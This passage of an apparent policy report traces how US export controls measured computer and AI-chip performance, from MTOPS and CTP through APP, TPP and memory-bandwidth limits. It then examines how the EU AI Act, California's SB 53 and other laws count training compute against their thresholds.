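Congress made the limits slower to revise while the researchers were recommending faster reviews. The defence authorisation act for 1998, which became law in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check each of these machines after delivery. The Stanford forecast had uncontrollable workstations reaching about 7,600 MTOPS by the time the act became law.

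Before raising the notice level, the President had to send Congress a report on the availability of comparable computers abroad, all potential military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level took effect 180 days after the report. At the average growth rate of the 1990s, the appropriate limit would rise by about 37% in that time.

The administration had promised in July 1999 to review the limits every six months, so each notice level arrived just as the next one was on its way:

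- The notice level rose to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000, and on 1 February the administration announced an increase to 12,500.
- The level of 12,500 took effect on 14 August 2000, eleven days after the President had announced 28,000.
- The level of 28,000 took effect on 26 February 2001. The President had by then announced a licence limit of 85,000.

In the autumn of 2000, this left two different limits in force for the same countries. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's rule, a computer rated at 20,000 MTOPS no longer needed a licence for a Tier 3 country, but until late February 2001 its exporter still had to give notice and could face an objection. The wait also encouraged officials to base limits on forecasts. The reports to Congress relied on industry figures on the processors that companies would be producing within the next six months.

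McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Congress cut one of the act's notice periods to 60 days in October 2000. They say this period applied to moving a country out of Tier 3, although the next two increases in the limit itself also took effect about two months after they were announced. In January 2001 President Clinton endorsed ending the controls on computers and asked the incoming administration to seek repeal of the act's requirements. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

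The requirement to inspect computers after delivery also became outdated. A Commerce official testified in January 2002 that there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer advanced enough to fall under the controls.

### GAO's verdict and the case for control

In December 2000 GAO called the whole system ineffective. Its main evidence was that engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. One was running at a research centre in Bangalore, India, a Tier 3 country. India also had a computing facility that advertised its own cluster design while on the US list of buyers with suspected links to weapons programmes.

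GAO was equally critical of the President's justification for the 2000 increases. The August report to Congress discussed clusters without mentioning that they already exceeded the proposed limit. It covered 22 military applications, while the follow-up study on which it drew listed 172 that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase released from control. The report also did not assess how any particular application would affect US security if another country acquired it.

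The figure of 172 counts applications by the rating of the machine on which somebody had run them. A program that ran at 25,000 MTOPS might run adequately at 5,000, and GAO acknowledged that the ratings only roughly indicated what an application requires. The count therefore overstates what the United States gave up by raising the limit. GAO's criticism of the method still holds, because the administration had looked carefully at the lower bound, by asking what was for sale, but had hardly looked for the upper one.

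The case for keeping controls rested partly on reported evasions. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that after the relaxation of 1996, Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. A Hong Kong distributor also allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence, and investigators traced it to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The Cox committee found that Chinese buyers had circumvented the rules and were joining smaller machines into clusters, and that China had resisted inspections. It recommended testing how well computers cluster before allowing their export, assessing the threat every year, and lowering the limits for China if inspectors could not get in.

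The stronger argument was that a cluster is a poor substitute for a machine that one manufacturer has designed as a whole. The Cox committee cites an October 1997 meeting of industry and government experts, most of whom agreed. They thought a hostile state could legally buy a roomful of processors but would need several years to write software that used them fully, and by then the best computers would be about ten times faster. On this view, the controls still delayed hostile states, even though they could not deny anyone raw processing power.

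That was a fair argument in 1997, but it weakened quickly. By the time of its report, the committee was also quoting the Livermore laboratory's judgement that money was the only limit on any country's access to computing power up to about 50,000 MTOPS. One expert told the committee that undergraduates were learning the programming techniques in standard courses. The delay probably still existed for the hardest problems, those whose parts must constantly exchange data. The government needed a way to identify the machines that handled those problems well, and MTOPS did not provide one.

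### How much of this was the formula's fault

The limits of 195 and 1,500, like the 100 Mflops limit before them, would have failed even with a perfect formula, because they were fixed numbers in a growing market. The only remedy was to revise them more often, but each increase released machines that could run another group of military applications.

The formula's ordinary errors were small by comparison. In December 1997 a group of officials, company representatives and academics found that the performance of real machines differed from their MTOPS ratings by a factor of 2, because designs varied so widely. GAO added that the rating depended too heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast a machine fetched data from memory. With the limit doubling every 13 months, an error of a factor of 2 had about the same effect as raising the limit a year late.

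Clusters and upgrades exposed a different weakness, which was that the rule counted individual machines. GAO listed clustering among the faults of MTOPS, and there was indeed no approved way to calculate a cluster's rating. But a better formula would hardly have helped, because buyers bought machines that were each below the limit, as Bell had foreseen in 1991. The same objection ruled out the replacements that a Commerce advisory committee considered in 2000, which included counting processors and using the standard Linpack benchmark. Other experts proposed tying the limit to the published list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. That would have kept the limit in step with the market, but it would still have applied to each machine separately.

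The CTP formula did do serious damage in one respect, because it gave commodity and vector machines much the same credit for the same theoretical speed. On the Cox committee's percentages, a vector machine might turn four to nine times as much of that speed into useful work. Since both types were rated on a single scale, every increase in the limit that freed an ordinary server also freed any vector machine with the same rating. When the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS to free a popular 32-processor server, it also freed specialised computers that were far more useful for weapons research and that only a few companies could make. A formula that weighted vector designs more heavily could have kept those computers under control for longer.

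Officials eventually came to the same view. A 2004 review by the Defense and Energy Departments identified a class of high-end proprietary machines that the government could still control, and the 2006 Federal Register notice cites CTP's failure to separate vector from commodity systems as a specific reason for abandoning it. Replacing the metric took longer than raising a limit. The 1998 act used MTOPS in its reporting requirements, and as late as January 2006 McLoughlin and Fergusson thought a new metric might need Congress's approval.

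## Adjusted peak performance and the AI chip metrics that followed

CTP's replacement came through quickly. In December 2005 the 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, agreed to use adjusted peak performance (APP). The President sent Congress the required report on 3 February 2006, and the new formula took effect in the United States on 24 April. The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) defines APP as a sum over all the processors in a computer:

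APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the number of floating-point additions and multiplications that a processor can complete per second on numbers of 64 bits or more. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Adjusted peak performance is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. Computers of up to 0.75 WT needed no licence except for export to a few embargoed countries.

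One of the rule's examples is a dual-core Itanium processor running at 4 GHz, which rates 0.0384 WT. That implies 32 operations per cycle, since 4 billion × 32 × 0.3 is 0.0384 trillion. A computer would need 20 of these processors to pass the limit, but only seven vector processors with the same raw speed, because each would rate 0.1152 WT.

The weights addressed CTP's most damaging fault, which was that it treated vector and commodity machines equally. Officials based them on a study of applications and on the Linpack benchmark, and called the 0.3 weight a "rough approximation". The three-to-one ratio is somewhat cautious, because the Cox committee's percentages implied ratios between four to one and nine to one. To count as a vector processor, a chip needed at least two vector units and eight registers of at least 64 numbers each, which excluded ordinary processors with a few multimedia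 instructions.

APP also dropped CTP's credit for arithmetic on short numbers. By 2006 cheap processors could do a great deal of this arithmetic for sound and video, which had inflated their CTP ratings by up to a factor of two. APP removed CTP's discounts for slow connections too. As a purpose-built machine, the 64 processors in the earlier example rated between 889 and 1,930 MTOPS under CTP, depending on the speed of their channels. Under APP they would together rate 0.000768 WT at any channel speed.

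The new formula did not solve the problem of clusters. Exporters still did not add up the performance of processors connected by a local network, and officials chose the 0.75 WT limit partly because Chinese commodity clusters were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Officials also considered formulas that included memory bandwidth (how fast a processor can fetch data from memory) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast processors can exchange data), but rejected them because the terms were hard to define or the calculation needed too much proprietary data. The later rules for AI chips included both quantities.

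### Why a 64-bit count misses AI chips

Simulating an explosion or the weather takes long chains of calculations in which rounding errors build up, so it made sense in 2006 to count 64-bit arithmetic. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. Chip designers can fit far more 16-bit or 8-bit units than 64-bit units into the same area, and AI chips do most of their calculations in the smaller units.

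Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, is rated at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and at most 19.5 trillion at 64 bits. APP counts only the 64-bit figure, one-sixteenth of the 16-bit speed, and multiplies it by 0.3. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic has an R of zero under the 2006 rule, and so an APP of zero, however fast it trains AI models. The officials who removed short operations from the formula had written that counting them brought "no offsetting benefit to national security". That was fair for multimedia instructions, but it stopped being true once short operations became the main way to train AI models.

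### Speed and interconnect, October 2022

In October 2022 the United States began controlling AI chips as such. The aim, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it, was to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier AI models. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was 4,800 or more.
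- It could exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

The A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 on the first condition and exactly 600 on the second. The second condition was included because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and a fast chip with slow connections seemed much less useful for this.

Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, Nvidia could avoid the restrictions by changing either one. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s but the same computing speed. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a similarly modified version of the A100's successor, the H100. The H100 was more than three times as fast as the A100, so Nvidia could now sell China a chip far above the rule's speed threshold.

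The slower links proved a modest handicap. In an April 2025 paper on chip exports, the think tank IFP cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's report that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Nvidia could sell the H800 freely for nearly seven months, by IFP's count.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The next rule, in October 2023, dropped the interconnect condition. It kept the product of speed and bit length and named it total processing performance (TPP):

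TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations. Speeds on data sheets already include that factor, so the exporter only multiplies them by the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The rule excludes the doubled speeds that some data sheets advertise for matrices in which half of the entries are zero.

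TPP weights each operation in proportion to the bit length of its numbers, so an 8-bit operation counts one-eighth as much as a 64-bit one. Under CTP it counts 5/12 as much, and under APP it doesn't count at all. If a chip's speed doubles each time the length of its numbers is halved, its TPP stays the same, so its designer can't lower the TPP by switching to shorter numbers.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed an export licence, regardless of its interconnect bandwidth. The rule covered the A800 and H800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) gives 17 November as the date it took effect, but according to IFP, the government told Nvidia on 23 October to stop shipping the H800 immediately.

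A limit on TPP alone would still have let buyers combine several small chips that were each below it. The rule added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the silicon that does the computing. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Lighter controls started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2.

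A chip of 200 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,000 would be less than half as fast as the main limit allows, but it would need a licence because its performance density is 10. To avoid this, the designer would have to spread the same performance over more than 338 square millimetres of silicon, which makes the chip more expensive. The lighter controls would still apply until the area exceeded 625 square millimetres.

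### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, accepted that cost. It used a full-sized piece of silicon of about 814 square millimetres with much of the arithmetic switched off. IFP gives its speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP is therefore

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

and its performance density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9. Both figures are just below the lines at which the lighter controls began, 2,400 and 3.2.

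The H20 was a top-class chip on every measure the rule did not count. The table gives Nvidia's rated figures for the server versions of its chips.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | What brought it under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Speed and interconnect, 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | TPP, 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Speed and interconnect, 2022 |
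| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | TPP, 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | An order to Nvidia, 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | TPP, 2023 |

With the interconnect condition gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s links that the H800 had lost. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which matters most for inference, when a chip runs a finished model. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every parameter the model uses from memory. The H20 can read 70 billion one-byte parameters about 57 times a second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens a second with a model of that size. At 2 operations per parameter, those tokens take 8 trillion operations per second, under 3% of what the chip can do at 8 bits, so a faster arithmetic unit would not help.

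IFP cites an estimate that the H20 was about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, with less than a sixth of its TPP. That roughly matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth. The speed advantage would not hold for every use, because a chip serving many users at once can read each parameter once for all of them, and with enough users arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. IFP agrees that the H100 is much better for pretraining, but argues that inference had also become part of making frontier models. Developers use it to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well.

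The rules also controlled whole machines. They barred exports for any "supercomputer" in China, defined as a system reaching 100 thousand trillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 thousand trillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit limit and fit into about 15,300 cubic feet. It took orders for about 1.3 million chips as a sign that buyers would build such systems.

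The figure of 2,700 depends on what counts as a 32-bit operation. IFP used the H20's speed of 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, the limit would be about 4,500 chips. IFP also noted that the definition left unclear whether the volume included cooling equipment and how much floor space it included.

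IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) had introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in AI chips, when sold separately. The government could extend these controls to any data-centre chip packaged with such memory, or it could set a separate limit on memory bandwidth. IFP thought the first option was simpler and the second easier to update. Shortly after the paper appeared, Nvidia disclosed that the government had acted against H20 exports under the supercomputer rule. The government's order also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, making the H20 the benchmark for bandwidth, which the published metric did not cover.

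### The H200 rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) relaxed the controls and made memory bandwidth a published limit. Officials would consider licences for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the standard type of working memory.

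The rule names two chips that qualify. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. AMD's MI325X is closer to the limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The TPP limit is 1% above the rating of this existing product, much as the 190,000 MTOPS limit of 2002 matched one popular server.

In 2006 officials found bandwidth too hard to define. The 2026 definition covers all traffic between a chip and its DRAM, whether the memory is inside or outside the chip's package. Any DRAM traffic that the exporter does not count as interconnect must count as memory bandwidth, so an exporter cannot keep traffic out of both counts by relabelling a connection. The definition also includes ordinary graphics memory, which IFP's first proposal would have missed. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*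 points to model design as another reason to count bandwidth, because mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are especially demanding of memory.

Redesigning a chip to qualify is harder under this rule than it was in 2022, when a chip escaped control if it was below either threshold. Now it must be below both to get the easier review. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes any model designed afterwards for China. Exporters must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch and report its interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, although the rule sets no limits on those last three.

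An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the stated figures. The limit is still a theoretical figure, as it was under CTP, but the rule adds the independent testing that the 1988 benchmark committee had wanted.

TPP also limits how much of a product can be shipped to China, where the total TPP shipped may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached China in August 2026, but that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

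### Counting by data centre, November 2026

Limits on the performance of individual chips did not prevent Chinese firms from renting Nvidia's chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. A customer using H200s would exceed it with 758 chips.

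The new quantity sums TPP over a site, so of these metrics it comes closest to measuring how much training a customer can do. At 16 bits, a TPP of 12,000,000 is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. With 40% utilization, a customer just below the threshold would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the number in the European AI Act. Training at 8 bits would take half as long on chips that are twice as fast at that precision, although the TPP is the same.

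Data centres count together if their operators have networked them to work as one. This goes further than CTP and APP did. But a customer could still rent from several unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at each. That would be easy for inference, where each user's request is a separate job, but awkward for training one large model. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

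The threshold also covers only chips that meet the existing definition of an advanced chip. In 2025 IFP placed the H20 outside that definition, in less restricted categories. If that classification still applies, a foreign data centre could rent out any number of H20s without any of them counting towards the 12,000,000. Chips designed to stay below the limits remain part of the market. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described compliant cards and foreign rentals as China's two routes to Nvidia's computing power, and said both were running short.

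The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media, because officials consider them less dangerous. These systems run on the same chips as other AI systems, with the same TPP, so the exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which none of these metrics measure. The rule also repealed a 2025 control on exports of model weights (a trained model's parameters), which used training compute as its test and was never enforced.

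## The thresholds in law and how they count

The repealed control on model weights belonged to a small group of rules, all written since 2023, that count the operations in a training run instead of rating a machine. The first was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. California's SB 53 adopted the higher number and the wording, and New York and South Korea also chose 10²⁶. The European Union's main threshold is 10²⁵.

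| Instrument | Operations | Effect of crossing the line | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological models) | Developer reports training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 | Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Law presumes "high-impact capabilities"; developer notifies, tests, reduces risks and reports incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
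| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Commission expects documentation and a copyright policy | In use, not binding | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer publishes a report on each new model and reports serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Legislature |
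| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Developer assesses and reduces risks and reports to the ministry | In force since January 2026 | Government, by decree |

*Beyond Training* also lists a British code of practice, still voluntary, that uses comparable figures. The EU amended its Act in 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date, but *Beyond Training* still gave 10²⁵ as the threshold in force that September.

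The European rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

### A presumption that developers can contest

The legal test under the AI Act is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute is only evidence of these capabilities, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can argue otherwise.

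A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which may be before training starts. With the notice, it may submit evidence that the model is less capable than expected from its training compute, such as benchmark results, forecasts, and details of the architecture and training data. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer cannot use safeguards to make its case, because a capable model with good safeguards still poses the risks that the Act is meant to manage.

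The Commission interprets "most advanced" relative to the current best models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The developer of a model just above the 10²⁵ threshold will then find it easier to show that its model is not among the most advanced, even if the threshold stays the same.

This procedure also helps when a new architecture uses a great many operations to little effect, because the developer can explain this and ask for an exemption. It does much less about a design that reaches frontier ability with, say, 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A model like this still meets the legal test, and the Commission can designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But developers have to notify the Commission only when a model reaches the compute threshold, so the Commission or the panel has to notice such a model first.

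Under the lower of the European Union's thresholds, which is only indicative, the Commission regards a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, and an unusually versatile model can fall below the threshold and still count as general-purpose.

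### Who may change the number

The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the 10²⁵ threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, by a delegated act, which does not need a new vote on the whole law. The guidelines cite better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object to the act, and can extend this by three more. The maximum of six months is about the same as the 180 days that the US Congress imposed on changes to the MTOPS limits.

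The Commission can revise its guidelines even faster. Its consultation draft of April 2025 set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10²² FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, and the final text of July raised it to 10²³. The Commission explains that several of the small models it used to set the first figure came from academic groups and non-profits, and were not the kind it wanted to regulate.

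California's SB 53 leaves it to the legislature to change which developers the law covers. An early version let the Attorney General adjust this by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's technology department will instead make nonbinding recommendations to the legislature each year. South Korea set its threshold by decree, which the government can amend without the legislature.

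Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give reasons for moving the threshold in either direction in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while a regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of AI are reasons to raise it. The study's forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Erben, Negele and colleagues wanted the Act to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year.

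### One run counted both ways

The guidelines accept a count from the architecture, such as the 6ND formula, a count from the hardware (chips × time × rated speed × utilization), or any other method that is accurate enough. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the hardware count, Meta's model card reports 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, and the 400 trillion that each chip sustained is about 40% of that:

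1.11 × 10¹¹ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware figure is about 16% higher. Erben and colleagues give a more detailed architectural count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, which lies between the two.

The main weakness of the hardware method is that it relies on an estimate of utilization. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would put Llama at 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 44% above the formula's result. This assumption can be far off for small models. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours on H100s, which comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 50% utilization. By the 6ND formula, a model of that size would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total. The longest run among the Commission's other examples used 36 trillion tokens, which would give a model of this size 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Most likely the chips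 ran far below 50% utilization, or some of the hours went on other work.

Across 23 models with enough published detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Under the Commission's guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30%, which is narrower than the typical gap between its own two methods. Developers' estimates should be closer together, since they know their own hardware utilization. Still, a developer whose counts come to 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ can report the lower one if it honestly believes that is the better estimate. Erben and colleagues had proposed requiring developers to report both counts and using the geometric mean, which for Llama would be 4.1 × 10²⁵.

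The hardware method works better when the architecture changes because it needs no formula for what the model does. Erben and colleagues prefer it for this reason and because it reveals fewer of a developer's secrets. But the Commission's definition of training compute requires separating different kinds of work done on the same chips, which this method cannot do.

The architectural method requires someone to derive the right formula for each design. The Commission offers 6ND only for "some dense large language models" based on the transformer, and its condition for using the formula appears to contain a mistake. It counts a model as large if its number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the text it takes in. Every language model meets this condition, since one-twelfth of even a million tokens is only about 83,000. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the guidelines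 cite for the formula, compared one-twelfth of the text length with the model's width. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it partly on texts of 131,000 tokens, one-twelfth of which is about 10,900. The width is not well above that figure, and attention roughly doubles the arithmetic on texts of that length. Meta used such texts for only about 5% of the training, so the total hardly changed. A developer that trained mainly on long texts could follow the guidelines exactly and report about half of the compute it used.

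### What "cumulative" includes

For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation, and the Commission takes this to mean, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The total can depend heavily on which computation is counted. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from that move, so a count that left out the search would miss 99.8% of the compute. Reinforcement learning of language models has the same structure.

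The study and the Commission agree on much of the detail, but not on all of it:

| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
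| Training the larger "teacher" model in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Earlier training of several models built into a new one | Counts in full | Only the largest counts |
| Experiments that taught the staff something | Does not count | Does not count |

Synthetic data is training material generated by another model. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave the computation used to generate it out of the count, because nobody can reliably tell which model wrote a dataset. But a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission followed it. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Under the exception for public data, a developer could publish its dataset and deduct the computation that went into it, but few will want to because their competitors would get the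 data too.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Suppose a developer trains a student of 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, with Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher. Training the student takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the teacher over the same text takes 2 × 405 billion × 10 trillion = 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the Commission's general rule would include. The total is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher do not count, although much of the student's ability comes from that training.

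The last disagreement in the table can change a model's compute count by a factor of ten. If a developer builds one large model out of ten that each took 10²⁵ operations, the Commission's count is at least 10²⁶ and the study's is 10²⁵. The Commission's total probably overstates what the combined model can do. But the study acknowledges that its rule would let a developer hide computation by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

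SB 53 is much briefer. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, and doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model, if the computation cost more than $5 million.

The European guidelines apply a different test when another company modifies a finished model. That company may become responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the European threshold itself.

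The one-third threshold is generous, because later training often achieves a lot with little compute. DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the total compute for its R1 model on the stage that taught it to reason. An outside company working in the same proportions would have turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model with a quarter of the original compute, which is below the threshold. Erben and colleagues also describe a stage in the training of Tülu 405B that taught the model which answers people prefer. It took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around one eighty-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

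### Wording that depends on the hardware

None of these laws weights operations by the bit length of the numbers involved. The Commission's guidelines state explicitly that all operations count equally, whatever their precision. A 4-bit multiplication therefore adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. Under the export formulas, it would count three-quarters as much (CTP) or one-quarter as much (TPP).

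Counting every operation equally, whatever the length of its numbers, is the better choice for a threshold that stands for capability. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. If the law had weighted operations by length, developers could have halved their totals by switching from 32 bits to 16, with almost no loss of ability. This may not hold for much shorter numbers, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Equal weight also makes the threshold cheaper to reach as numbers get shorter. Halving their length typically doubles a chip's speed, so a developer that moved from 16 bits to 4 could reach 10²⁵ operations in about a quarter of the time, for about a quarter of the rental cost.

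The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations, which it defines as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this definition is too broad, because it would count merely copying a number. It is also too narrow, because a run that did its multiplications on integers would contain hardly any floating-point operations, however capable the model. APP had a similar flaw, because it gave chips without 64-bit arithmetic a rating of zero. A court might well read the Act according to its purpose, but the Californian wording avoids the problem.

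BitNet, a variant of the transformer, comes close to such a case. Its weights are all +1 or −1, so multiplying by a weight only keeps or flips a number's sign, and most of the computation is addition. Erben and colleagues suggest that for large models of this type, the 6 in the 6ND formula could fall to as little as 0.16. A run that counts as 10²⁶ operations under the usual formula would then count as 2.7 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold.

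However, that coefficient comes from energy use. The study compares 7.66 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition in a 16-bit transformer with 0.20 in BitNet, and divides 6 by the ratio. None of the laws counts energy. Removing the multiplication leaves one of the two operations, so the total can fall by at most about half, to 5 × 10²⁵. The study's advice to count the operations that the hardware actually performs also leads to the higher figure.

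Analogue hardware would be a harder case. In a common design, the chip stores each parameter as an electrical conductance and receives each input as a voltage. The resulting currents add up on a shared wire, producing the sum of thousands of products in one step. There are no separate operations to count and no floating-point numbers, so the hardware method has no natural rated speed to start from, and a count of operations actually performed would be close to zero. The only usable figure is the number of operations a digital chip would need for the same multiplication.

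On spiking hardware, artificial neurons send each other brief pulses and otherwise stay idle. A pulse causes additions only in the neurons that receive it, so the number of operations depends on how active the network is. If 5% of the neurons fire at each step, a count of actual events would be about a twentieth of a count that assumed every connection was active. The Commission's general formula, which multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a full forward and backward pass, does not fit spiking networks that learn without a backward pass.

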